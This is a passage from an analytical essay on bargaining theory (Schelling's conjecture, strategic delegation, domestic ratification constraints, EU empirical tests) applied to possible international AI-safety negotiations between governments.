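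Leventoğlu and Tarar see the dilemma as a reason for secret negotiations. If neither leader can address the public, neither can make a pledge that would be damaging to break, and both gain 20 instead of 16. Schelling suggested the same remedy in 1956 for two parties that both feared a stalemate. Putnam notes that most professional diplomats value secrecy, and that public controversy over the Panama Canal seems to have made both sides less flexible.

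However, this argument omits a drawback of secrecy. A negotiator who cannot make a public pledge can only assert that the legislature would refuse, so both sides are back to cheap talk. Secret talks therefore suit governments that already know a lot about each other's domestic politics. A government with a real cap and a sceptical counterpart may need some publicity to be believed.

Dutta models bargaining as repeated attempts by two sides to commit to their demands. In each round, both sides announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. If not, each side decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, and accepting carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round, and the delay makes any eventual deal worth less to them.

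The side that faces the larger penalty for conceding gets the larger share, as Schelling would expect, and patience also helps. When both sides face very large penalties and are equally patient, they divide the gain in proportion to those penalties. If A's penalty is twice B's, A gets two thirds of the 40 units in the burden example, or about 26.7, which leaves it with a burden of about 43.3.

An extreme demand can backfire in this model by strengthening the other side's commitment. If A demands nearly the whole gain, B has almost nothing to lose by refusing. A more moderate demand gives B more to lose and so more reason to give way.

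Dutta is more optimistic than Leventoğlu and Tarar about what happens when both sides can commit. Negotiators who know each other well avoid outcomes that are worse for both, so they agree at once and neither incurs the penalty for conceding. Negotiators who know each other less well may start with incompatible demands and soften them over several rounds.

The difference comes partly from each model's assumptions about the audience at home. In Dutta's model, a leader who has held out through one failed round can ask for less in the next without penalty, while in Leventoğlu and Tarar's the leader is still held to the original pledge whenever the deal comes. Dutta defends his assumption by arguing that public reaction may follow the latest news and that voters notice an open concession more easily than a quiet change of position. That seems plausible for a technical dispute over testing thresholds,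 but less so for a simple promise that opponents can quote years later.

Dutta also assumes that each side knows how much the other would lose by conceding. His model therefore explains why a constraint that both sides can see is valuable, but it does not help B decide whether an unverified constraint is real.

### Does bluffing ruin a reputation?

The usual objection to treating these claims as tactics is that governments negotiate with each other repeatedly. If B catches A in a lie, it will stop believing A's envoys, even when they are telling the truth. Schelling makes a similar point about commitments. A negotiator who retreats from one may reveal that it was a fraud, and the other side will then doubt the next commitment.

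The size of this penalty depends on how often A will need B's trust. Suppose a successful bluff gains A 25 units today. Later, A will face *n* negotiations in which its legislature really does have a cap of 45, and each is worth 25 units to A if B believes the claim and nothing otherwise. If B discovers the bluff with probability *e*, A's expected loss is 25 × *e* × *n*, so A gains on average if *e* × *n* is less than 1. With two such negotiations ahead, bluffing benefits A if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. With five, the chance must be below 20 percent.

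B may rarely discover a bluff. A bluff that works produces a deal at 45, and nobody finds out whether the legislature would have approved 50. An easy vote for the deal only hints that it would have. B learns most when it holds out and A suddenly accepts, but even then A's envoy can say that opinion in the legislature has shifted. Such shifts do happen, so B cannot be sure the original claim was a lie.

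The penalty also has to fall on someone who cares about it. A president who will leave office before the next negotiation can take credit for today's agreement, while a successor faces B's distrust. For that president *n* is close to zero, although it may be large for the country. Putnam says that how far reputations pass between governments and their negotiators is an important empirical question. Robert Strauss, the American trade negotiator in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, was credible partly because he had shown that he could win support at home, a record that a successor would not automatically inherit.

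Institutions that stay in place have more reputation to lose. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Career diplomats who expect to face the same counterparts for twenty years are in a similar position, so B may reasonably give more weight to their account of the legislature than to that of a political appointee in the last year of a presidency. B can also check the claim against the legislature's voting record, which remains available when the negotiators change.

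Governments can discourage bluffing by negotiating in stages. Schelling recommends dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side always has something to lose by destroying trust. The gradual path in the superintelligence draft would do this for an AI agreement, provided the stages came quickly enough for the same people to be present at several of them.

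## The case that governments choose their own constraints

Schelling describes negotiators who bind themselves with bets, statutes and public pledges. A government can get a similar effect by choosing its negotiator. If it sends an envoy who cares less about AI safety than it does, the envoy will refuse terms that the government would have accepted. The refusal is sincere, so testing it will not expose a bluff. But the government may have chosen the envoy to get a better deal.

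Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal appoints a delegate, for example when a president picks a chief negotiator or voters elect a president.

Arvaniti and Habla (2020), in the working-paper version of *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, trace strategic delegation to three articles from the 1980s about company owners who reward their managers for sales as well as profits. Such a manager produces more than one who cares only about profits, and rival firms that know about the contract produce less. The owner therefore earns higher profits than rivals who told their managers to maximise profits.

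### How a less committed envoy gets more

The burden example in the earlier sections divided a fixed total of 100 units. In the next example, two countries also decide how much safety to produce, so a tough envoy can reduce the total as well as shift the burden.

Each country chooses a level of safety effort *s*, which costs it *s*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each country values every unit of effort at 1, whichever country supplies it. Each principal sends a delegate who values a unit at θ. A delegate with θ = 1 shares the principal's preferences, and one with θ = 0.4 cares 40 percent as much about safety as the principal does. Everyone knows both delegates' values of θ.

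1. Without a deal, each delegate sets the home country's effort alone and raises it until another unit costs as much as the delegate thinks it is worth. Another unit costs *s*, so country 1 supplies θ₁ and country 2 supplies θ₂.
2. With a deal, the delegates count what each unit is worth to both of them, so each country supplies θ₁ + θ₂.
3. The deal raises the delegates' combined payoff by (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2. They use a side payment to split this gain equally, which requires country 2 to pay country 1 the amount ¾(θ₂² − θ₁²). If the amount is negative, country 1 pays.
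4. Principal 1 judges the result by its own values, so its payoff is 2(θ₁ + θ₂) − (θ₁ + θ₂)²/2 + ¾(θ₂² − θ₁²). The three terms are the value of total safety, the cost of country 1's effort and the side payment.
5. A small increase in θ₁ changes this payoff at the rate 2 − (θ₁ + θ₂) − 1.5θ₁. The payoff is highest where the rate is zero, which gives the best reply θ₁ = (2 − θ₂)/2.5.

If country 2 sends a like-minded delegate, country 1 does best with a delegate at θ = 0.4. If both principals reason this way, the only equilibrium is for both to send delegates with θ = 4/7, or about 0.57.

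| | Effort per country | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both send like-minded delegates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only country 1 sends a hawk (θ = 0.4) | 1.4 | 2.45 | 1.19 |
| Both send hawks (θ = 4/7) | 8/7 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

When country 1 alone replaces a like-minded delegate with a hawk, total safety falls from 4 units to 2.8, which reduces its benefit by 1.2. But it saves 1.02 on its own effort and receives a side payment of 0.63, so it gains 0.45 overall. Country 2 also saves on effort, but it loses the same amount of safety and makes the side payment.

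Country 2 ends up with less than the 1.5 it would have had if nobody had proposed talks. It still accepts the deal because the hawk already controls country 1's policy. If country 2 walked out, country 1 would supply only 0.4 units of effort and country 2 would get 0.9. Country 2 does better by sending its own hawk. Against a delegate at 0.4, its best choice is a delegate at 0.64, which raises its payoff to 1.35 and cuts country 1's to 1.73.

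If both sides send hawks, each gets 1.63, rather than the 2 it would get had each sent a like-minded delegate. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but it is more harmful than the one with public pledges because two hawks also agree on less safety. The talks still help, since effort is 8/7 rather than the 1 they would reach without talks.

This example is the simplest case of a carbon market model in the published version of the paper, Arvaniti and Habla (2021). In the model, the governments of two countries negotiate how many emission permits to issue and how to divide them, and firms then trade the permits. A country that receives more permits than it needs can sell the rest, so the division works as a side payment.

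### When one country cares less

Countries seldom value safety equally, and the incentive to send a hawk is much stronger for the country that values it less. If country 2 values each unit at 0.5 instead of 1 and both countries' costs are unchanged, country 1's best delegate values a unit at 0.76, while country 2's values it at only 0.10, a fifth of country 2's own valuation.

Each country now gets 0.92 from the talks. Without them, country 2 would get 0.63 and country 1 would get 1.0. The deal raises total safety from 1.5 units to 1.71, but country 1 loses by negotiating because its side payment of 0.43 is more than the extra safety is worth to it.

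Arvaniti and Habla find that, when costs are equal, both countries gain from a negotiated carbon market only if the smaller valuation is at least three quarters of the larger or less than three tenths of it. Countries with very unequal valuations can both gain because a delegate's valuation, θ, cannot fall below zero, so the less concerned country cannot send anyone tougher than a delegate with θ = 0.

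Using published estimates of climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, they conclude that a carbon market between any two of China, the European Union and the United States would leave at least one of the pair worse off than no agreement. An agreement on non-tradable emission caps would benefit both. Side payments normally make agreement easier because the winners can compensate the losers, but here they also reward a country for appearing to want the agreement less.

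*Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler 2016) reaches a similar result for a looser arrangement, in which countries link their carbon markets but each still decides alone how many permits to issue. In an example with figures for China and the European Union, linking benefits both if each government sets its own permits. If governments can instead appoint officials to set them, China's best choice is someone who gives climate damage no weight. China still gains from the link, but the European Union's payoff falls from 0.34 to 0.33. The European Union therefore refuses to link because it expects China to make that appointment.

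### Can hawks make talks worthless?

In the example with equal countries, hawks use up most, but not all, of the gain from talks. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, reach a bleaker conclusion about voters who elect the governments that negotiate. When pollution is fully global, voters choose politicians who pay no attention to the environment, and the agreement achieves nothing. The median voter, whose views are in the middle of the electorate, can even be better off if governments cannot negotiate at all.

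The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about costs. Arvaniti and Habla point out that Buchholz and colleagues treat the benefit of each extra unit of emissions as constant. Politicians who ignore the damage then have no reason to stop emitting, so emissions grow without limit whether or not countries negotiate. If the benefit of each extra unit shrinks as emissions rise, even a politician who ignores the damage stops at some point, and equal countries send delegates who care about the damage at least somewhat.

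But the more hopeful result also depends on the assumed benefit curve. When Arvaniti and Habla use another common curve, under which extra emissions remain profitable at any level, equal countries send delegates with θ of one third or less. Emissions are then higher than if the countries had never negotiated, and both countries are worse off. Climate economists have estimates of how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises, but nothing comparable seems to exist for AI safety, so we cannot tell from these models whether a negotiation between hawks would be better than none.

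### When it pays to send a dove

A government does not always gain by appointing a delegate who cares less about safety than it does. In the example, if there are no talks, each government does best with a delegate who shares its preferences. Country 2's effort does not depend on country 1's, so a delegate who cares less would only make country 1 supply less safety than it wants.

The bias can also reverse. *Strategic Delegation of Environmental Policy Making* (Roelfsema, 2004) models two countries whose firms compete in a third market and whose pollution stays at home. If the governments set pollution taxes separately, a median voter who cares enough about the environment elects a politician who cares even more. That politician commits the country to a high tax, and production moves to the foreign firm. If the foreign government also cares about pollution, it responds by raising its own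 tax, so the home firm loses less business.

When the same governments cooperate on taxes, voters elect politicians who care less about the environment than they do, and all but the most environmentally minded voters choose someone with no concern for it. For voters with fairly strong preferences, cooperation produces lower taxes than separate decisions. Habla and Winkler note that the preference for greener politicians disappears if pollution is fully global. That preference is therefore more relevant to local harms from AI, such as faulty medical software, than to global risks.

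Doves can also be useful inside an agreement. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, study treaties that many countries can join and that ask members to take account of only part of the harm they do to one another. If a treaty counts half of the damage that each delegate reports, a principal can cancel the discount by appointing a delegate who cares twice as much about the damage as the principal does.

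The outcome depends on who decides whether a country joins. If principals decide first and then appoint their delegates, the members' delegates completely undo the discount. The treaty then requires as much as an ambitious one and attracts just as few members. If the delegates decide on membership, a sufficiently modest treaty looks undemanding to them and they all join. The resulting level of effort is the best possible by the principals' own standards.

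This result relies on a treaty that applies a fixed discount to whatever the delegates care about. Nobody has proposed such a formula for AI, and it would be hard to write one for inspections or training limits. Still, the model is a counterexample to the view that delegation always weakens agreements.

### Constraints that a government writes into the treaty

A government can also choose a constraint through the terms it signs. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) ask why democracies sign so many environmental agreements that they may not keep. In their model, a government negotiates a treaty with a penalty for non-compliance and then faces an election. The winner decides whether to comply.

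Suppose the parties in an AI version of the model disagree about the cost of a safety commitment. The safety-minded party puts it at 4, the median voter at 6 and the industry-minded party at 10. If the penalty for breaking the commitment is above 10, either party would comply, and if it is below 4, neither would, so in both cases the treaty doesn't affect how people vote. If the penalty is between 4 and 10, only the safety-minded party would comply, so the election decides whether the commitment is kept.

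Either party can use this to stay in office. A safety-minded government sets the penalty just below 10. The median voter would rather comply at a cost of 6 than pay a penalty of nearly 10, so they have a reason to re-elect the party that will comply. An industry-minded government sets the penalty just above 4, so that the median voter would rather pay it than comply. In both cases the government deliberately signs a treaty that only the safety-minded party would comply with. The foreign government agrees because the model allows side payments.

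If holding office is valuable enough, governments of both kinds prefer such a treaty to a stronger one or none. They also promise more than they would without an election, partly to make up for the chance that nobody will keep the promise.

Battaglini and Harstad cite the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as an example. American negotiators had aimed only to return emissions to their 1990 level because they expected resistance in the Senate. After Vice President Al Gore took charge, they accepted a 7 percent cut. An official involved later said Gore expected the issue to win votes in the 2000 presidential election. Gore lost, and the new administration abandoned the treaty. These events fit their model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Gore wanted a larger cut and hoped the Senate would change.

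Their statistical evidence is mixed. Across 151 countries and 31 treaties, democracies were more likely to sign. The model also implies that treaties signed by democracies should reduce emissions less, but the data support this only after a correction for lasting differences between countries. Without the correction, treaties appear to reduce emissions more when democracies sign them.

The model suggests that a president who gives the common warning "my successor may not keep this" in AI talks could be describing a weakness that the president's own negotiators wrote into the text. China, for example, could respond by asking for terms that both American parties would have reason to keep. A larger penalty would give them that reason, as would an investment that makes compliance cheaper, such as shared equipment for verifying how data centres use their chips.

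### Which assumptions hold for AI safety

The basic incentive arises whenever both sides benefit from an effort that each would prefer the other to make. Reducing the worst AI risks is such an effort, because a pandemic designed with AI's help or a system that escaped human control would cross borders. Each government therefore benefits from the other's precautions and would prefer to take fewer of its own.

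Rivalry is the main difference from climate policy. A country that restrains its AI developers may fall behind one that does not, and the models of shared pollution leave this out. To add rivalry to the example, suppose that each unit of effort a country supplies beyond its rival's lowers its payoff by a further 0.2 and raises the rival's by 0.2, and that the delegates share this concern. Without talks, each country now supplies only 0.8 units and gets 1.28. With talks, both send delegates at about θ = 0.49, supply 0.97 units and get 1.47. Rivalry makes both governments choose tougher delegates, but it also makes an agreement more valuable, because neither side falls behind if both show restraint.

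The models also allow side payments. The United States and China are unlikely to pay each other cash for AI safety, though export licences for chips or trade concessions could serve the same purpose. In the models, countries choose hawkish delegates even without side payments. Arvaniti and Habla show that two equal countries choose delegates at θ = 3/5 without side payments and at θ = 4/7 with them.

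A more important assumption is that the delegate controls national policy if the talks fail. A minister who runs domestic AI policy might, but a diplomat would not. If each principal instead takes back control after a failure, it supplies one unit, as it would have done without talks. A tough delegate then has less influence on what the other side stands to lose, and both principals choose θ = 3/4.

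| Arrangement, with equal countries | θ of each delegate | Effort per country | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side payments; delegates set policy if talks fail | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| No side payments; delegates set policy if talks fail | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Side payments; principals set policy if talks fail | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.88 |

A hawkish envoy is therefore less of a problem if someone else decides what the country does if talks break down. Arvaniti and Habla note that neither country can then lose by negotiating, since its fallback is the policy it would have chosen anyway. They also cite an earlier finding that a ratification vote limits how far governments will go in appointing hawks. In the example, country 2's legislature would reject the deal that gives it 1.19 if a refusal restored the 1.5 that each country had before the talks.

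Two other assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that effort can take any value, so in the models a slightly tougher envoy produces a slightly weaker deal. Many AI commitments are closer to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to admit foreign inspectors, so a slightly tougher envoy may make no difference or may prevent the commitment altogether. The second is that envoys know each other's preferences and bargain efficiently, so they always reach an agreement. The models therefore leave out deadlock, the main risk of sending a tough envoy to real talks.

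### Did the government really choose the hawk for this purpose?

Strategic delegation works only if the other side knows what the delegate wants. Arvaniti and Habla say that a principal's incentive to send a hawk comes entirely from this knowledge. They think it is reasonable to assume the other side has it, because senior political figures usually have well-known agendas. That is plausible for an American official who has spent years testifying to Congress about AI. It is less plausible for a Chinese official who has never made their views public and whom a foreign government may know only from the talks. A counterpart who cannot tell a real hawk from a moderate posing as one has only cheap talk to go on.

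Public instructions do not solve the problem, because the principal can change them in private. A president might announce that a hawk will lead the talks and then tell the hawk to settle. If the other side suspects this, the hawk's reputation gives the president little bargaining power.

The delegate must also be hard to replace or overrule, just as the third party to Schelling's bet must be hard to buy off. After two hawkish delegates have agreed on an effort of 8/7, their principals could meet at a summit and agree on 2 instead, which would raise each principal's payoff from 1.63 to 2. An American president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, so a hawkish secretary is a strong constraint only if the dismissal would hurt the president politically, for instance because the secretary has powerful allies in Congress.

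Voters cannot reverse their choice as easily as a president can replace an envoy. An elected government usually stays in office for years, which makes it a more credible commitment. But voters are much less likely than a president to choose somebody for the effect on a negotiation, and they can choose only from the candidates who stand. Aytimur, Boukouras and Schwager (2015), in *The Citizen-Candidate Model with Imperfect Policy Control*, show that an election can have a single candidate who is not the median voter's first choice, even when running costs almost nothing. An election result is therefore weak evidence of a bargaining strategy, although it is harder to undo than the appointments that look most deliberate.

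Governments also have many other reasons to appoint hawks. They may choose the head of a delegation for loyalty or expertise, or to balance factions. The real appointments in this literature show how hard it is to identify the motive. Habla and Winkler suggest that the European Union sent a strong signal in 2014 when it made Miguel Arias Cañete, a centre-right politician whose family had been involved in the oil industry, its commissioner for climate action. But each member state nominates one commissioner, and Spain's governing party nominated one of its own senior members, a choice that would have made sense without any climate talks.

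Arvaniti and Habla give a similar example from the first Trump administration, whose nominees for environmental posts included a coal lobbyist and an official who had called carbon dioxide the "gas of life". They read the nominations as a signal of the president's views. If so, the president appointed people who agreed with him, which corresponds to a delegate with θ = 1 in their model. Evidence of strategic delegation would have to show that the principal cared more about the shared goal than the delegate did.

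The same applies to AI. If a president who sees little danger in AI appoints an envoy who agrees, the envoy's refusals express the president's own reluctance. If the president wants an agreement but appoints that envoy anyway, the president has chosen the constraint. The envoy would behave the same way in both cases, so the counterpart has to look at the president instead. It could offer the president directly the terms that the envoy has already refused. A president who wants a deal would have a reason to overrule or replace the envoy, unless doing so would lose more support at home than the deal is worth.

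Governments can also bind themselves without appointing anybody. Habla and Winkler argue that a country that builds long-lived, carbon-intensive power plants commits itself to high emissions, much as it would by appointing a hawkish minister, because closing the plants early would be expensive. Large data centres could have the same effect in AI. A government that has helped to pay for them can truthfully say that a limit on training would waste the investment. As with a hawkish envoy, giving way would bring a real loss, but governments and companies build data centres for many reasons besides bargaining. Data centres are harder to undo than an appointment, though, and they are visible by satellite.

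## Whether a domestic constraint improves the deal or prevents it

A government has little reason to fake a domestic constraint or create a real one unless constraints bring better deals. The claim that they do is called the Schelling conjecture, and in formal models it holds under fairly narrow conditions. The other side usually has to know about the constraint, the ratifiers must not be too hostile, and a breakdown in the talks has to be damaging. The statistical evidence comes almost entirely from the European Union, where constraints seem to have helped governments in treaty negotiations but not in ordinary lawmaking.

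### When nobody knows how the vote will go

In the burden example, both envoys knew what A's legislature would accept. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) models negotiations without that knowledge. The players divide a fixed gain, each cares only about its own share, and the ratifier votes yes or no at the end.

If A's envoy knows the legislature's limit and only B is uncertain, the constraint may or may not help A, but it does not endanger ratification, because the envoy has no reason to sign a deal that exceeds the limit. If A's envoy is uncertain too, the legislature may reject a deal that both envoys expected to pass. Iida found that A can still do better on average in this case than it would without a legislature.

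Suppose, for example, that the cap is either 45 or 35, and both envoys think 45 is 90 percent likely. They could sign at 35 and be sure of approval, but that would leave B with only 5 units, so they sign at 45. A's average gain is 22.5 units, compared with 20 if it had no legislature, even though one deal in ten fails. B's average gain is 13.5. The legislature helps A only if the chance that the cap is 45 is above 80 percent. At 75 percent, A's average gain falls to 18.75.

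A government unsure what its legislators would approve could ask them in advance. Iida (1996) found that such polls can make matters worse, as can the prospect of renegotiation after a refusal. Legislators who expect their answers to influence the terms have a reason to sound tougher than they are. An American president who polled senators before AI talks would face this problem.

*Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1996) found that cooperation is more likely when interest groups tell Congress what a treaty would do, especially when Congress would otherwise have refused. AI developers know more than most senators about what a testing rule would involve, so their endorsement might reassure a doubtful legislature.

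### Giving someone else a veto

If constraints help, a negotiator might want to add one by giving another official a veto. A defence ministry with a veto, for instance, would have the same effect as the legislature's cap in the burden example. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, found that this choice depends on what the foreign government knows and on how closely the official's preferences match the negotiator's.

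In a related model Mo published in 1994, two countries' domestic factions also bargain over the gain. A faction can reject a deal, hoping to make the next proposal itself. Humphreys explains that this can help the negotiator because, if a strong domestic faction would demand a lot from the foreign government, that government gains less by waiting and so offers the current negotiator more. But Mo also found that a negotiator can do worse when a domestic veto player becomes more demanding.

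Humphreys reworked Mo's 1994 model so that the faction could veto a deal but never take over the negotiation. The veto then had no effect in either direction. Mo's results had come from the possibility of a domestic rival replacing the negotiator. His model therefore supports the warning "my successor will be tougher" better than the warning "my legislature will refuse".

### How hostile the legislature is

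In the burden example, A's government always prefers a lighter burden, so a tighter cap helps it until the talks collapse. But a government that cares about AI safety may want to accept a fair share of the burden, because an agreement that requires too little of the government's own companies would not reduce the danger enough.

Suppose A's president thinks the right burden for A is 42, and that the negotiators would settle on 50 if there were no legislature.

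| Legislature's cap | Deal | Distance from the president's preferred burden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 |
| 45 | 45 | 3 |
| 38 | 38 | 4 |
| 32 | 32 | 10 |

A mildly hostile legislature moves the deal towards what the president wants. A very hostile one moves it so far past that point that the president would have preferred to negotiate without a legislature, even though the talks still succeed.

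Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that trade agreements contain more protection the more the executive and the legislature disagree, and that the Schelling conjecture holds only when the legislature is not too hawkish.

They then added an election, so the executive cannot be sure what the next legislature will want. With this uncertainty, more disagreement makes ratification more likely to fail, reduces the executive's influence over the foreign government, and makes the expected agreement more protectionist. A hawkish legislature is therefore less useful in bargaining when an election is close.

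The political scientist Robert Pahre added another condition, summarised in König and Slapin's *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (2004). If the executive controls the fallback, meaning the policy that applies when there is no deal, and can set it close to what it wants, a hawkish legislature can only help it. If the legislature controls the fallback, the result is the same as Milner and Rosendorff's. In the United States, Congress controls most of the fallback for AI, because a president needs a statute to put new duties on private developers. A moderately sceptical Congress might therefore help a president who wants an agreement, while a very hostile one would probably produce a weaker agreement than either government wanted.

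### When both sides have legislatures

In most of the models so far, only one country has a legislature and the other is a single actor. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, lets both negotiators face ratifiers. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the other side gets a worse one.

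This result assumes that each side knows how constrained the other is. Tarar found that without this knowledge, the outcome can be the exact opposite of what the Schelling conjecture predicts. In one equilibrium, the two sides agree late, and both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. A highly constrained negotiator sometimes keeps the advantage under incomplete information but cannot rely on it.

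Delay alone can erase the advantage of a domestic constraint. Suppose A's cap of 45 is real, but B doubts it for three rounds, and each lost round destroys a tenth of the deal's value. A then gains about 18, instead of the 25 it would have gained if B had believed it at once, and B gains about 11. If neither had a legislature, each would have gained 20. American and Chinese officials have little reliable information about each other's domestic politics, so such delay is a serious risk in AI talks.

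### A legislature that holds out for more

In most of these models, a ratifier has no influence if it prefers the negotiated deal to no deal. Humphreys shows that such a ratifier can still help its negotiator if talks resume after a refusal.

In his model, two negotiators take turns making proposals, and a ratifier has to approve whatever they agree on. If the other negotiator or the ratifier rejects a proposal, the status quo continues and the other side makes the next proposal. All three prefer any deal to permanent disagreement, and prefer an early deal to the same deal later.

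The legislature's influence comes from the order of proposals. Suppose B makes an offer that A's envoy would accept. A's legislature knows that A's envoy will make the next proposal, which will be better for A. If the legislature does not mind waiting, it will refuse B's offer. B foresees this, so it makes a better offer at once and the legislature approves it. An observer would see an easy vote and might conclude that the legislature had no influence.

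The size of the effect depends on how patient the negotiators and the legislature are. Suppose both negotiators value a deal one round later at 90 percent of its value today. If B makes the first offer and there is no legislature, A gets about 47 percent of the total gain, or 19 of the 40 units in the burden example. If A has a legislature that receives even a small share of A's gain and values next round's deal at 95 percent, A's share rises to about 66 percent, or 26 units, because B has to bargain as if it faced the legislature directly. A legislature less patient than A's envoy has no effect.

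The legislature also needs a stake in how good the deal is. If the deal only divides money and the legislature receives none, it gains nothing by waiting and so does not influence the offer. Humphreys concludes that a negotiator would benefit from promising a patient ratifier part of the proceeds. A senator whose state would gain or lose from rules on data centres already has such a stake.

When the talks cover several issues, the effect depends on which issues the legislature and its own negotiator disagree about. A negotiator benefits from a legislature that is more extreme on the issue that divides the two countries. The negotiator is worse off if the legislature disagrees on an issue where the two negotiators agree, because the other side can then win the legislature's vote with a concession that is worthless to the negotiator. For example, suppose the negotiators for countries A and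 B disagree about inspections but both want a simple incident-reporting system. If A's legislature wants a more elaborate system, B can offer that instead of giving way on inspections.

A domestic constraint can also leave both negotiators worse off. Humphreys gives an example with two very impatient negotiators and a patient ratifier. Without the ratifier, one negotiator proposes exactly what she wants, and the payoffs are 10 for her and 9 for her counterpart. With the ratifier, she has to make a concession, and she makes it on the issue she cares about less. Her counterpart cares a great deal about that issue, so the payoffs fall to 9.7 and 8.3. This happens only when negotiators are so impatient that each would accept the other's ideal deal rather than wait.

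### Elections instead of ratification votes

Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, point out that formal ratification is rare and that leaders more often worry about the next election. In their model, a foreign government negotiates with a country before and after an election between a dove and a hawk. The foreign government can ask for a moderate concession, which either candidate would accept, or a large one, which only the dove would accept. If a large concession is already in force when the hawk wins, the hawk can credibly threaten to leave the agreement, so the foreign government gives up the concession to preserve the agreement.

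The effect on the first round of talks depends on how people vote. If voters judge leaders by past results and dislike large concessions, a dove who needs their support will refuse to make one. The dove then gets the bargaining advantage that Schelling described, even though no legislature votes on the deal.

If voters instead ask who will get better terms next time, the hawk's ability to renegotiate helps the hawk win re-election. A moderate agreement that both parties would keep removes this advantage, so a hawk who cares mainly about re-election may refuse one that would benefit both countries. The hawk may also sign the large concession, intending to renegotiate it after winning, though Melnick and Smith consider this less plausible. The usual belief that hawks get better deals than doves therefore holds only for some kinds of voter.

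A leader who says "I cannot sign this before the election" could be telling the truth about the electoral damage, even if most voters would benefit from the deal. The foreign government also has reason to wait, because it can ask for more if a dove wins. In the model, both sides often postpone an agreement when an election is imminent.

In the recent paper *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty that has winners and losers in each. They study how the rules for bargaining within a country affect its bargaining power abroad. Laboratory evidence on ratifiers seems to be scarce. In experiments on coalitions, a player with greater bargaining power can end up worse off when the members settle part of the division after the coalition forms. Those games include no one who has to ratify the result, so they provide little evidence about legislatures.

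### Tests on European Union laws

The European Union is a convenient place to test the conjecture because its governments negotiate constantly and each answers to a parliament. In the usual test, researchers ask experts where each government stood on an issue and use Nash's bargaining solution to predict the outcome. They repeat the prediction with extra weight for governments that face domestic constraints. If constraints bring better deals, the second prediction should be closer to what happened.

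Bailer and Schneider (2006) found in *Nash versus Schelling?* that models with domestic constraints did not predict much better than standard ones. The best version combined the formal powers of domestic institutions with ideological differences. Versions that used ideology alone or counted the threats made in the negotiations predicted poorly. This is some evidence that a government gains little by making threats unless a domestic institution could carry them out.

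The chapter's example is the 1999 dispute over a directive on chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands objected to a plan to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, and the Belgian and French ministers were under pressure from their chocolate makers. The opponents delayed the directive for many years, but the final law allowed the fats and kept an exception they had opposed for British and Irish milk chocolate. Domestic pressure gained them the delay and a modest amendment requiring the fats to come from developing countries.

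Schneider, Finke and Bailer ran a larger comparison of models in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010), using data on 66 legislative proposals that the EU's Council discussed in 1999 and 2000. In interviews, more than 150 experts identified 162 disputed issues and placed the governments' positions and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper measured domestic constraint by multiplying the power of each parliament's European affairs committee by the ideological distance between that committee and the government.

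| Prediction | Average error, in points | Issues predicted to within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 63 |
| Nash solution | 21.0 | 70 |
| Nash solution with domestic constraints | 22.9 | 63 |
| Nash solution with voting power | 25.5 | 74 |
| Nash solution with the importance of the issue to each government | 19.5 | 73 |

Adding information about domestic constraints made the predictions slightly worse. The model that was most accurate on average included how much each government cared about the issue, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that governments that care more tend to have less power. If so, a government known to want an AI agreement badly is likely to have less bargaining power, and claiming that its legislature constrains it may not make up for that.

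The test is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it appears, because national parliaments do not ratify European laws. A parliamentary committee can at most instruct its minister how to vote, and in many countries it cannot even do that. In most of Europe the government also comes from the parliamentary majority, so government and parliament seldom disagree strongly. The measure therefore captures pressure on ministers rather than a vote that could block a deal.

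Adding domestic constraints to the model gave mixed results on issues where every government had a veto, which is where constraints might be expected to matter more. On the 39 unanimity issues under one of the two legislative procedures, the model with constraints did slightly better than the plain Nash solution, with an average error of 16.1 points instead of 16.3. On the unanimity issues under the other procedure, of which there were only 12, it did worse, with an error of 24.1 instead of 22.0.

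### Tests on the Treaty of Amsterdam

The Treaty of Amsterdam, which the member states negotiated in 1996 and 1997, fits the theory more closely because every country had to ratify it. König and Slapin studied more than 200 issues from the negotiations. They used opinion polls to estimate the views of the party whose votes each parliament needed for ratification, and counted a country as constrained in any area where that party's supporters opposed further European integration.

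König and Slapin compared several bargaining models by how closely their predictions matched the actual treaty. For changes in policy, the most accurate model had the European Parliament bargaining with Finland, the most constrained state. For changes to institutions, the most accurate bargaining model had the Dutch government, which chaired the talks, negotiating with Denmark, again the most constrained state. They conclude that domestic constraints may have been a greater source of power than the right to make the first proposal.

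Part of this result follows from König and Slapin's assumptions. They treat each extra constraint as extra patience, and in their bargaining model the more patient side gets a larger share. Finland, with five of six possible constraints, therefore automatically receives about 81 percent of the gain when bargaining with the Dutch, who have one. On institutional questions Britain had no constraints, so the model implies that it would accept the other side's first proposal in full, which König and Slapin admit is unlikely. The good fit is still informative, since the treaty could have been far from Finland's position, but it does not show that Finland's parliament was the reason the treaty was close to it.

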